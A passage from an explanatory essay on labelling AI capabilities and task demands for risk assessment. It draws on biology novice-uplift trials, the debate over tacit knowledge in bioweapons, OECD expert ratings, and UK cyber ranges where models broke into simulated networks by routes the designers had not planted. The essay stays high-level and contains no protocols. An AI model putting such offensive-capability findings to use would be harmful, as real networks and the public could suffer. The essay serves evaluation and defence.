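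The assessor may not need an exact label for the missing task. If the brewery's threshold is a 1% chance of finishing the project, the system exceeds it if its chance at the fifth task is more than 0.010/0.017, or about 0.58. Experts who can't agree on a precise level might still agree on whether the chance is above 0.58. If they can't, the task is a good candidate for the next benchmark.

These limits apply only when the missing task is an extra step the project requires. If the list instead omits a way around a difficult step, the true score can be higher than the calculated one. Sealed flasks raised the brewery's product from 0.017 to 0.18, ten times the supposed maximum. Auditors who look only for missing steps would find reasons to lower the risk estimate but none to raise it.

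## Trials with people: do hands-on labels predict where AI fails to help?

A "high manipulation" label implies a prediction that a trial can test. If dexterity is the bottleneck, a chatbot should help newcomers choose methods and materials but make little difference to how well they do the hands-on work. In the brewery, newcomers with a chatbot would pick a better strain of yeast but contaminate as many flasks as newcomers without one.

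### The Active Site trial

Active Site, a nonprofit that measures what AI can do in biology, ran the largest test of this kind in a real laboratory. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the trial, which randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to two groups. One group of 76 had the internet, with AI tools blocked. The other 77 had the internet plus the leading models of mid-2025 from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the usual safety filters. Most participants were undergraduates, and half came from biological subjects, so as a group they lacked laboratory experience more than knowledge of biology.

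Each participant could attend up to 39 four-hour sessions in a fully equipped laboratory over eight weeks. The researchers gave them goals but no protocols or equipment training. Participants had to choose materials from an inventory that included irrelevant ones, and they could attempt each task as often as they liked. The scientists who judged the samples didn't know which group had produced them.

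The three core tasks, which model parts of making a virus, were growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA and producing a harmless virus. There was also a warm-up in measuring small volumes with a pipette, and a final task in measuring RNA. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* lists the success rates:

| Task | Internet only | Internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
| Pipetting | 78% | 82% |
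| Growing cells | 55% | 69% |
| Assembling DNA | 18% | 16% |
| Producing a harmless virus | 12% | 18% |
| Measuring RNA | 7% | 10% |
| All three core tasks | 7% (5 of 76) | 5% (4 of 77) |

None of these differences is statistically significant. The clearest sign that AI helped was in growing cells, which requires sterile handling and judging by eye whether the cells look healthy. Among people who stayed to the end (attended at least 35 sessions), 51 of 64 succeeded with AI (79.7%) and 40 of 64 without it (62.5%). A gap this large in AI's favour would appear about one time in 40 if AI made no difference.

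This evidence is decent but not conclusive. Hong and colleagues tested four tasks separately without adjusting for the number of tests, which gives almost a one in five chance of at least one false positive. Excluding dropouts could also bias the result if AI affected who stayed. But other measures support the result. Counting everyone who started, the AI group succeeded about six days sooner on average, and its successful members typically needed three attempts instead of four.

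AI may even have helped with pipetting, the task closest to pure dexterity. The median participant passed after about two days with AI and three without. One statistical test of these times favours the AI group, while another shows no clear difference.

The labels' prediction did worst on the DNA task, which starts with analysis on a computer. To decide how many people they needed, Hong and colleagues had assumed success rates based on pilot simulations. They expected AI to help most with assembling DNA and least with growing cells, much as a manipulation label would suggest:

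| Core task | Assumed rates, without AI → with AI | Actual rates |
|---|---|---|
| Growing cells | 53% → 58% | 55% → 69% |
| Assembling DNA | 58.5% → 85.5% | 18% → 16% |
| Producing a harmless virus | 42% → 63% | 12% → 18% |

In percentage points, the gains were in the reverse order. The comparison between tasks is rough, because participants chose what to work on, some tasks became available later than others, and nobody could start the virus task before succeeding at the cell task. Still, the trial does not support the idea that AI helps with the thinking but not with hands-on lab work.

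A small gain from AI on a hands-on task also doesn't show that the skill is hard to teach. Both groups named YouTube as the most helpful resource, ahead of any single AI model. Videos can show how to hold an instrument or what healthy cells look like, and the internet group had them too. AI may therefore have added little because the videos already taught manual skills quite well.

### What nine completions can show

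Only nine people finished all three core tasks, so chance could have reversed the main result. Two more completions in the AI group would have put it ahead. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 18.8% and 40.4%. At the lower rates they observed, a trial of this size had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling.

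Whether the trial rules out a worrying effect depends on whether the effect is measured as a difference or a ratio. The 95% confidence interval for the difference between the groups runs from 9.9 percentage points in favour of the internet to 6.9 points in favour of AI. For the ratio of the two success rates, it runs from 0.24 to 2.62. The data therefore rule out a gain of 15 points but not a doubling from 6.6% to 13%. The ratio probably matters more for security, because doubling the chance that each dangerous attempt succeeds doubles the expected number of successes, however small the chance was.

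The researchers combined all five tasks in one statistical model and estimated that AI makes success on a typical task of this kind about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this analysis after seeing the results, so it deserves less weight than a planned one. They also divided the tasks after the warm-up into 22 steps and found that the completion rate was higher in the AI group for 21 of them. The 21 results aren't independent, because only people who had completed one step could go on to the next, and an early lead tends to last. Still, the pattern suggests that AI helped people get started.

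The completions also provide a rare check on the rule of multiplying success rates to combine tasks in a chain. Multiplying each group's rates on the three core tasks predicts between two and three completions in total, but there were nine. This is partly because people had to succeed with cells before starting on the virus, so the multiplication counts the cell task twice. But even without the cell task, the rates for DNA and virus production predict only about four completions. The same people tended to succeed at both tasks, and those who left early failed at everything. An assessor who multiplied the average rates would have underestimated the chance of finishing by a factor of almost four.

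Experts did not foresee the result. Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, surveyed 30 biosecurity experts, 17 virologists and 30 "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate predictions. They asked what share of each group would complete the core tasks:

| Forecasters (median answer) | Internet only | Internet and AI |
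|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| Virologists | 30% | 40% |
| Everyone surveyed | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The virologists, who know the work best, made the least accurate forecasts, mainly because they overestimated what newcomers could do by themselves. This fits the worry that experts find it hard to imagine being a beginner. But there were only 17 virologists, and the differences between the groups of forecasters could be due to chance.

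### The failures that were not at the bench

In the DNA task, participants first had to work out on a computer which of 17 pieces of DNA to use and how to join them, then join them in the laboratory. In the original records, 60 people in the AI group requested materials, and 56 of them requested the correct ones, but only 12 finished the task. This suggested that AI had got nearly everyone through the computer work and that most had then failed because they lacked laboratory experience.

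In November 2026, Rodriguez and colleagues, from SecureBio and RAND, checked this against the participants' laboratory notebooks. Many people whom the records counted as correct had requested several pieces of DNA, with the right ones somewhere among them. It was as if a newcomer at the brewery had ordered half the yeast catalogue and received credit for ordering the right strain. The notebooks revealed which pieces each person had used in the final attempt:

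| AI group, DNA task | Original records | Notebooks |
|---|---|---|
| Requested materials | 60 | 60 |
| Made a usable choice | 56 | 29 |
| Finished the task | 12 | 12 |
| Success rate after a usable choice | 21% | 41% |

Of the 31 people without a usable choice, 27 had used the wrong pieces and four had the right pieces but the wrong method.

This moves most of the failures to the computer step. Forty-eight people requested materials but never finished. According to the original records, four of them failed at the computer and 44 failed later. According to the notebooks, 31 failed at the computer and 17 failed later. An assessor using the first count would have wrongly labelled the DNA task as limited mainly by manipulation, when most people had failed at the computer.

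The 41% figure is closer to an upper limit than an estimate. Rodriguez and colleagues write that nobody can know whether the people who chose wrongly would have failed at the bench anyway. They may well have been less careful or less able than the others. Because the figure is based on each person's final attempt, someone who chose correctly, spoiled the experiment and then switched to a wrong choice would also count as a failure at the computer, even though they first failed at the bench. The true rate of hands-on success probably lies between 21% and 41%.

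Even so, the reanalysis suggests how much correct advice could have helped. If all 60 people had made a usable choice and 41% had then succeeded, about 25 would have finished instead of 12, raising the AI group's success rate from 16% to 32% without any improvement in dexterity. Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models give better advice on this one choice, so they might have a large effect on a task that looks manual.

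The reanalysis covers only the AI group. The internet group may have made just as many wrong choices, so the reanalysis can't show whether the AI advice was worse than none. In the original records, the AI group requested materials sooner than the internet group but chose the right ones about as often, which suggests the advice saved time without improving the choice.

Batalis recommends asking what researchers measured in any AI safety test and which claims that supports. Here the records showed whether the right items appeared on a request, and readers took this as evidence that people knew how to use them. A coarse label can lead to the same mistake. "Assembling DNA" includes a step that requires no hands-on work, so a single label for the whole task can't show where people fail. Assessors should divide a task until each step depends mainly on one skill, then check what people did at each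 step instead of inferring it from the outcome.

### When the whole task is on a computer

If physical work were the main obstacle, AI should help novices much more on tasks that involve none. Zhang and colleagues found large gains on such tasks with models of the same generation in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*. They gave biology novices difficult problems from eight benchmarks, with up to 13 hours for the longest, and AI raised their accuracy from about 5% to just over 17%. The study describes this as 4.16 times more accurate, but that figure is an odds ratio, and accuracy itself rose by a factor of about 3.5.

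The gains varied a great deal between tests:

| Test | Internet only | Internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
| Designing DNA fragments | 16.7% | 77.8% |
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | 10.4% | 41.3% |
| Virology Capabilities Test | 5.1% | 27.7% |
| Long virology problem | 58.2% | 53.4% |

AI didn't help with the long virology problem, probably because the researchers had given everyone the paper that explained the method. AI also added little in the laboratory, where people already had a good source in YouTube.

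In the benchmark in the table's top row, AI made a huge difference to designing DNA fragments, but in the Active Site trial it often failed people who had to choose DNA fragments. Both tasks need computation and no dexterity, so the three skill labels can't explain the difference. One possible reason is how people posed the question. The benchmark came with a precise written problem, and the people who attempted it could program. The laboratory newcomers in the trial had to work out what to ask and which data to give the model. Rodriguez and colleagues found that the 2025 models performed badly when given poor prompts. Not knowing what to ask may therefore be a separate obstacle, which a better model can partly remove.

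On most of the tests, the models scored higher alone than novices did with AI. On a test of molecular biology, the best model scored 49.2% alone, while novices with AI scored 25.3%. On a set of practical research questions, the scores were 60.5% and 42.2%. The synergy ratios are therefore about 0.5 and 0.7, so novices failed to use much of the models' capability. On Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard questions, novices with AI scored 27.8% and the best model alone scored 21.1%, but some participants had found questions from that test online, which may explain part of their lead.

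Novices who deferred more to the models tended to score higher, but deferring is a good strategy only if the model is usually right. In the DNA task at Active Site, a participant who trusted a wrong answer could lose days of work and had few ways to recognise the error beforehand.

Both studies therefore measure a combination of the model's ability and people's skill in using it, as Luca Righetti, a co-author of the Active Site trial, points out in an article for METR (2026). He notes that 40% of that trial's AI group never uploaded an image, although images might have helped the models work out what had gone wrong. More use might not have been enough, because neither heavy use of AI nor the number of images predicted success with cells.

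The computer study also had few participants on some tests. Ten people without a scientific background answered all the written and multiple-choice questions. Another 47, with technical backgrounds, did the programming and long problems, usually one each. So the size of the gain on any one test is uncertain, but it is hard to doubt that there was a gain overall.

### The dispute over tacit knowledge

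These results have not settled an older debate about whether a lack of know-how keeps newcomers from making biological weapons. Both sides have serious arguments, though partly about different things.

In *Tacit Knowledge*, Olvera argues that finding instructions was never the hard part, since people have published protocols for decades. She compares biology to plumbing or surgery, which people learn by watching someone and then failing repeatedly under supervision. A protocol may tell the reader to handle a sample gently, but how gently depends on the sample, the volume and the instrument. A novice can ruin the sample without knowing why, and therefore not know what to ask a chatbot. Olvera's main historical example is Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult with specialists and perhaps a billion dollars. Its attempted biological attack harmed nobody because the cult made mistakes at several steps.

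In *Rethinking the De-skilling Narrative in AI and Biological Weapons Policy* (*Georgetown Journal of International Affairs*), Ben Ouagrham-Gormley argues more broadly that communal knowledge disappears when a team splits up, so no individual can acquire it from text. She describes a Soviet weapon that one institute designed and another facility had to produce. The second facility had detailed protocols and samples, yet needed five years and a visit from the original team. A novice also can't tell whether an AI's instructions are correct, and the 27 people who used the wrong DNA are good evidence of this.

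Her Soviet example is better evidence for tacit knowledge than for a manipulation label. Even after the visitors had filled the knowledge gaps, the facility spent three more years adapting the process to local equipment and conditions. That work is mostly experimental reasoning, which AI may learn sooner than dexterity. The facility was also trying to produce a military weapon, and a small group might settle for much less.

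Brent and McKelvey argue in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk* (2025) that safety assessments rely too heavily on tacit knowledge. They point to a Norwegian ultranationalist who carried out complex chemical syntheses to build a bomb, and try to identify which requirements of such a project a language model could put into words. In long conversations with three models from 2024, they obtained guidance on recovering a dangerous virus that they judged accurate. This is a good reason not to assume that tacit knowledge can't be explained. But a conversation can't show whether a novice would have followed the guidance correctly, and the bomb, unlike a virus, did not require keeping anything alive.

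The cult and the bomber also show the limits of arguing from famous cases. People can always find a well-funded group that failed or a determined individual who succeeded to support their side, but we need to know how many of those who tried succeeded, and individual examples don't show that.

Jia and colleagues at SecureBio rely on their learning times instead, and argue that the simplest route to misuse needs only the basic skills. Training material for these is widely available, and many protocols tolerate mistakes. The Active Site trial partly supports their estimates for people without a teacher. Without AI or a teacher, the median participant passed the pipetting test after about three days, faster than the "weeks" SecureBio estimates for manual techniques. Growing cells took the median participant 45 days, which fits the estimate of weeks to months for completing a whole procedure.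 Hong and colleagues say the cell-growing result challenges the assumption that people need a mentor for this work.

The same trial also gives the sceptics some support. Only 6% of participants completed all three core tasks, even though they worked in a well-stocked laboratory with harmless materials and no need to hide. They didn't have to obtain anything or set up the equipment, and they worked on the tasks separately instead of combining them into one project. Olvera and Ben Ouagrham-Gormley could fairly reply that the trial removed many of the obstacles they had in mind.

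The evidence so far suggests that SecureBio is right about basic hand skills and that Ben Ouagrham-Gormley is right that novices can't check the advice they get. These positions are compatible. If bad advice stopped many people who had the necessary hand skills, then the know-how barrier was real in 2025, but part of it came from the quality of advice, which is where AI is improving fastest.

### The evidence each side would need

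Repeating the DNA task with one extra group could test the central disagreement. The researchers would give that group the correct choice of DNA and method, leaving only the bench work. If about 41% succeeded, planning was the main bottleneck, as SecureBio's reanalysis suggests. If the rate stayed near 21%, most of those who chose wrongly would have failed anyway, and the sceptics would be right that hands-on skill is the main obstacle. With about 80 people attempting the task in each group, close to the size of Active Site's groups, a trial would detect a difference between 21% and 41% roughly four times out of five. The first trial cost $1.9 million, but METR identifies finding skilled staff, especially for operations, as a bigger obstacle than money.

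To support Olvera's claim about apprenticeship, the trial would need another group with a human mentor at the bench. If newcomers with a mentor did far better than those with flawless written advice, the text would clearly be missing something. If they did about the same, it would be hard to maintain that supervised practice is essential for these tasks. A group with an AI that watched through a camera could show whether the text fell short because a mentor can see the newcomer's work.

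Ben Ouagrham-Gormley calls for close observation of working scientists who use AI, including what problems they meet and how they solve them. This would show whether AI helps them adapt a method to a new place, which no trial of separate tasks can measure. Testing her claim about communal knowledge also requires comparing groups. Researchers could give an established team and a team of strangers the same unfamiliar but harmless project, with and without AI, and see whether AI narrows the gap between them.

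To support their view, Brent and McKelvey and SecureBio would need newcomers to complete a whole harmless project, from choosing a method to checking the product, without a mentor and in a laboratory that nobody had prepared for them. Eight weeks is probably too short, since the median person without AI took more than six weeks just to grow cells. If most newcomers still failed after several months with accurate advice, the barrier would be higher than SecureBio believes, regardless of how long each skill takes to learn.

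## How labels go out of date

The laboratory trial used models from mid-2025. Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make several of the mistakes that held the trial's participants back, so a feasibility label based on the trial would already need to be reviewed.

A demand label can go out of date even if AI stays the same, as the sealed flasks showed. A new service can have the same effect, for example if a contract laboratory starts growing yeast to order. Agreeing on an order then replaces the brewery's transfer, and the demands for perception, manipulation and social skill change from (2, 4, 0) to perhaps (0, 0, 2). The imaginary yeast system has a social level of 4, so its chance of success at this step rises from 0.047 to 0.88. Kits and laboratory robots can lower a demand in a similar way. Demands can also rise, for instance if suppliers start asking every customer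 for a licence.

The task list also goes out of date when people find another way to reach the goal. If a company begins selling dried yeast that works as well as fresh, the brewery no longer needs a culture. The labels for all four tasks could still be accurate, but the tasks would no longer be necessary.

### The same questions, five years apart

The OECD has twice asked experts to rate AI on the same questions from its tests of adult literacy and numeracy. According to the OECD's *Changes in AI capabilities in literacy and numeracy between 2016 and 2021*, 11 computer scientists met for two days in 2016 and rated AI yes, no or maybe on each question. In December 2021, 11 experts, six of them from the first panel, gave ratings from 0% to 100%. Four specialists in mathematical reasoning by AI added numeracy ratings under revised instructions in September 2022.

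The OECD counted a question as solvable if most of the experts with a definite opinion said yes. The table shows how the share of solvable questions changed, in percentage points:

| Questions | Full panels | The six repeat raters |
|---|---|---|
| Literacy, whole test | +25 (55% to 80%) | +37 (48% to 85%) |
| Numeracy, level 3 | −19 | +39 (54% to 93%) |
| Numeracy, level 4 and above | −35 | +40 (20% to 60%) |

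The panel had changed over those years, and so had the system that some of its members imagined, while AI surely hadn't become worse at arithmetic. Staneva explains in *AI and the Future of Skills, Volume 2* that some experts rated a single system that had to read tables, process images and interpret graphs, while others imagined a narrow system for each kind of question. Five experts gave low ratings to almost every numeracy question, and four gave mostly high ones.

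Even the repeat raters didn't all keep the same system in mind. One of them, Vasile Rus, lowered his average numeracy rating from 70% to 2% because he now assumed a more general system. The average for all six rose from 58% to 67%, but without him it would have risen from 56% to 80%. His new reading of the instructions therefore hid about two thirds of the improvement the other five saw.

The majority rule exaggerated the fall in numeracy. The experts were almost evenly split on many of the harder questions, so one vote could change a question's label from solvable to unsolvable. When the OECD averaged the ratings instead, numeracy still fell, but by less on these questions.

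### Language tasks since 2022

The OECD's experts rated occupational tasks in July 2022, which was unlucky timing because ChatGPT was released four months later. They judged that AI was capable of basic reasoning and language processing. One task was to review and summarise a set of emails for an office.

*Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026) tested later models on text-based work. More than 12,000 examples of work from O\*NET tasks were divided among 41 language models, and people with experience of the work rated the answers from 1 to 9. A rating of 7 or more meant a manager would accept the answer without edits. On tasks that take a person about an hour and a half, the leading models' success rate rose from roughly 60% in the second quarter of 2024 to more than 70% in the third quarter of 2025.

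The comparison with 2022 is loose, because the OECD collected opinions about a few tasks while Mertens and colleagues graded answers to thousands of others. It still shows that a label can go out of date without becoming false. "Capable of basic language processing" is true of every current model, but it doesn't help anyone decide which office work a model can finish without an editor.

How fast a feasibility label ages also depends on its wording. Mertens and colleagues found that success falls only slowly as tasks get longer. A tenfold increase in length lowers the log-odds of success, the natural logarithm of *p*/(1 − *p*), by 0.27. Going from 60% to 70% raises the log-odds by

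ln(0.7/0.3) − ln(0.6/0.4) = 0.44

so the newer models should succeed 60% of the time on tasks that are 10<sup>0.44/0.27</sup>, or about 40, times as long. If an assessor had written "AI succeeds at 60% of 90-minute tasks", the label would have been wrong by ten percentage points after 15 months. If the label had been "AI succeeds 60% of the time on tasks of up to 90 minutes", the time limit would have been wrong by a factor of 40. Both describe the same improvement.

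### Cyber ranges

A change of ten points in 15 months would give assessors time to revise their labels, but they had much less time in computer security. The UK AI Security Institute tests models on cyber ranges, which are simulated networks that a model tries to break into. In April 2026, it reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete The Last Ones, a simulated attack on a small, weakly defended company network.

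The institute then built a series of harder ranges. According to the AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), the hardest of them has stronger security controls and no deliberately planted way in. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, reports that it took five months to design, build and secure. The institute's chief executive had expected it to hold "for a lot longer" than it did:

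| OpenAI model | Runs that solved Zero Energy | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) lists the main caveats. The model's cyber safeguards were off, no security team was watching, and a setup error gave it a head start. These are good reasons not to assume that the public version could break into a real company. They matter less for judging how fast capabilities are changing, since GPT-5.6 Sol presumably had similar advantages and still failed every time.

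Results can go from no successes to all successes without a sudden leap in ability. The Last Ones has 32 steps. If a model had one attempt at each step and the steps were independent, raising its success rate per step from 90% to 98% would raise its chance of finishing from 3% to 52%. A feasibility label for a whole project can therefore go out of date much more abruptly than the labels for its individual tasks.

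Zero Energy also shows how a task list goes out of date. The models got in by routes the institute had not intentionally placed. An assessor who had labelled every route the designers knew about could still have had no label for the one a model used.

### Which experts misjudge the speed

Experts don't always underestimate AI by the same amount, so assessors can't apply a single correction. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts, including his own, with 18 months of results. He concluded that superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, AI experts underestimated it less, and company leaders slightly overestimated it. Most of what the leaders predicted for six months ahead took between six and 18 months.

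Some of the misses were very large:

| Question | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics | 32% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | 23% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| When AI solves an open problem on the level of the Millennium Prize problems | About 2054 (median of over 1,000 AI researchers) | OpenAI published an AI solution to a Millennium Prize problem in September 2026 |
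| OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined annualised revenue | $90 billion by the end of 2026 (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |

Todd's own two forecasts in the table were higher than those of most people on the forecasting panel he had joined.

The OECD's experts also forecast how AI would perform in 2026. Three members of the 2016 panel, its strongest sceptics about numeracy, expected AI to manage 40% of the hardest numeracy questions by then, which was less than the full panel thought AI could already do. In 2021, the majority view of a new panel was that AI would answer every literacy and numeracy question by 2026. Given what models can now do in mathematics, the 2021 forecast looks far more accurate, but it was also easier to make, because the later panel was looking five years ahead instead of ten and had already seen large language models.

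But forecasters have also overestimated AI. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) checked *AI 2027*, their own scenario of very rapid progress. They found that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the pace they had predicted, a figure they later raised to about 75%. In the laboratory trial described earlier, both superforecasters and virologists expected AI to raise the share of newcomers who completed the core tasks, but it didn't.

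People may underestimate how quickly models learn to solve well-defined problems and overestimate how quickly this changes what happens in a laboratory or a business, which would explain these cases. Todd notes that most forecasters, including him, were right to expect no large effects on GDP or employment yet. The pattern rests on few cases, only one of which involved laboratory work, but it is still a reason not to apply the same correction to every label. An assessor who made all the experts' dates earlier would probably improve the forecasts for code and mathematics but might worsen those for bench work.

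Todd attributes part of his error to how he read benchmark scores. He hadn't fully appreciated that a rise from 2% to 4% is about as large a step as one from 10% to 20%, and much larger than one from 10% to 12%. Under the success formula used for the yeast system, with a slope of 1, those three rises correspond to capability gains of 0.71, 0.81 and 0.20 levels. Forecasters should therefore extrapolate capability levels and then convert them into percentages.

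### Do manipulation labels last longer?

Labels for physical manipulation seem likely to go out of date more slowly than labels for social skill, because a better language model reaches millions of people on the day of its release, while a better robot has to be built, bought and set up.

The evidence is too thin to confirm this. In June 2025 the OECD put AI at level 2 for both physical manipulation and social interaction, but a single rating can't show how fast AI is improving. The OECD plans to release a full version of its scales once it has a systematic way of updating them. The persuasion experiments of 2026 show that chatbots are now very good at one social skill, but they used a different measure, so comparing their results with the OECD rating wouldn't show how much AI has improved. Cyber ranges involve no physical manipulation, so they provide no evidence about that skill.

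Mertens and colleagues left out purely physical work, so their results by type of job could easily mislead someone looking for evidence about dexterity. The models had their highest success rate, 69%, in installation, maintenance and repair, but they did only the written parts of those jobs. Their lowest rate, just under 50%, was in legal work.

Even if robots improve slowly, labels for manipulation could go out of date quickly. Companies can profit from selling kits, services and machines that spare customers awkward handling, and each of these can lower a task's manipulation *demand* even if no robot becomes more dexterous. The label "this transfer requires dexterity" may therefore become wrong within a year, even if "no robot can do this transfer" stays true for much longer. Other demands, such as winning a colleague's trust, are harder to remove with a product.

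A fair test would repeat the same physical and social tasks every year. Robots could pick up toy blocks and unload a dishwasher, the OECD's examples for levels 2 and 4, while chatbots could try to persuade new groups of volunteers on a fixed set of issues. After three or four rounds, researchers could compare the rates of progress on physical and social tasks.

### Why a higher score may not mean progress

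The yeast system has a manipulation level of 1, and the transfer demands level 4. Suppose the brewery buys a better robot arm and the system's level rises to 3. The gap shrinks from three levels to one, the chance of a clean transfer rises to 0.27, and the product for the project becomes

1 × 0.50 × 0.27 × 0.73 = 0.098.

This is the same product that resulted earlier when a second rater put the demand at 2 instead of 4. The results match because the formula uses only the difference between capability and demand, *c* − *d*, so raising *c* by two levels has the same effect as lowering *d* by two levels.

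The brewery's score could rise from 0.017 to 0.098 because the robot improved, because the new panel was more lenient, or because the flasks now have wider necks. Wider necks make the project easier, but a more lenient panel raises the score without any change in the brewery. A changed score can't be read as progress in AI unless the labels were held fixed.

Often both numbers change at once. Suppose the system improves from level 1 to level 2, and a new panel lowers the demand from 4 to 3 for the same flasks. The assessor can separate the two effects by scoring both systems with both labels:

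| | Old label (demand 4) | New label (demand 3) |
|---|---|---|
| Old system (level 1) | 0.017 | 0.044 |
| New system (level 2) | 0.044 | 0.098 |

Comparing last year's published score with this year's makes the project look nearly six times as likely to succeed. Within either column, where the label stays the same, the improvement is only about two and a half times. The OECD's full-panel numeracy figures also compare scores across a change in labels, but the new raters were stricter, so the change hid progress instead of exaggerating it.

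This calculation assumes that the assessor knows the system's level. If the assessor doesn't, testing the system on another handling task can help. On a task with a manipulation demand of 3 that nobody has relabelled or redesigned, a system at level 1 should succeed 12% of the time and one at level 3 should succeed 50% of the time. If the new arm still succeeds about 12% of the time, the higher score for the yeast project came from the label.

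### Keeping labels current

Every label needs the date the raters made the judgement, not the date it was published. A feasibility label also needs the system's name and version, since "AI in 2026" could mean GPT-5.6 Sol, which never solved Zero Energy, or GPT-6.2 Astra, which always solved it.

As with the stages of a cyberattack, assessors should store demand and feasibility labels separately, so that a new model or a new kit changes only one of them. They should also keep the old values, which are needed to fill in a table like the one above.

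To measure progress, assessors also need an anchor set, a group of tasks whose wording, conditions and scoring never change. The security company Irregular has one for cyber, made up of 226 FrontierCyber challenges. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34 of them and GPT-6 Astra solved 86, a difference that a change of panel or instructions can't explain.

An anchor set has to be fairly large, because chance alone can produce a large gap in a small sample. Yellow's *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts* reports that the first version of Mythos completed The Last Ones in three of ten attempts and a later version did so in six. Both versions attempted the same range, but two equally capable versions would produce a gap at least that large in the later one's favour about one time in eight.

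Anchor sets also go out of date. noze's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of exploiting software flaws, but 39% on a version rebuilt with flaws from the previous three months. The older flaws may have been easier, or the model may have met them in training. Either way, a perfect score shows only that the model's ability is above the range the test can measure. Assessors should introduce harder tasks while models still fail some of the old ones, and run both sets on the same models for a while to connect the two scales. Recording time and cost also helps, because the two Astra models can't be distinguished by their success on Zero Energy, but the newer one needed less than half the time and money.

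Staneva lists repetition at regular intervals among the OECD's requirements for its measures. A fixed interval is a useful minimum, but a yearly review in March 2026 would have missed everything that happened on the institute's ranges that year. Some events should trigger a new rating straight away:

- A model completes an anchor task that every earlier model failed. It shouldn't matter whose model it is. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* notes that an OpenAI model soon became the second to complete one of the institute's simulated attacks.
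- The cost or time of completing an anchor task falls by half.
- A new kit, service or machine takes over part of a labelled task, or suppliers change whom they will serve.
- A test or a real incident reveals a route that isn't on the task list.

The safety margin can help set an expiry date for labels unaffected by these events. Suppose the brewery's threshold is a 5% chance of completing the project. If its chances at the other tasks stayed the same, the system would reach that threshold when its chance at the transfer rose to 0.05/(0.50 × 0.73), or about 0.14. That requires a manipulation level of about 2.2, up 1.2 from the present level. If manipulation improves by half a level a year, the system will reach the threshold in a little over two years. If it improves by two levels a year, the label should expire in seven months, or sooner if perception is also improving.
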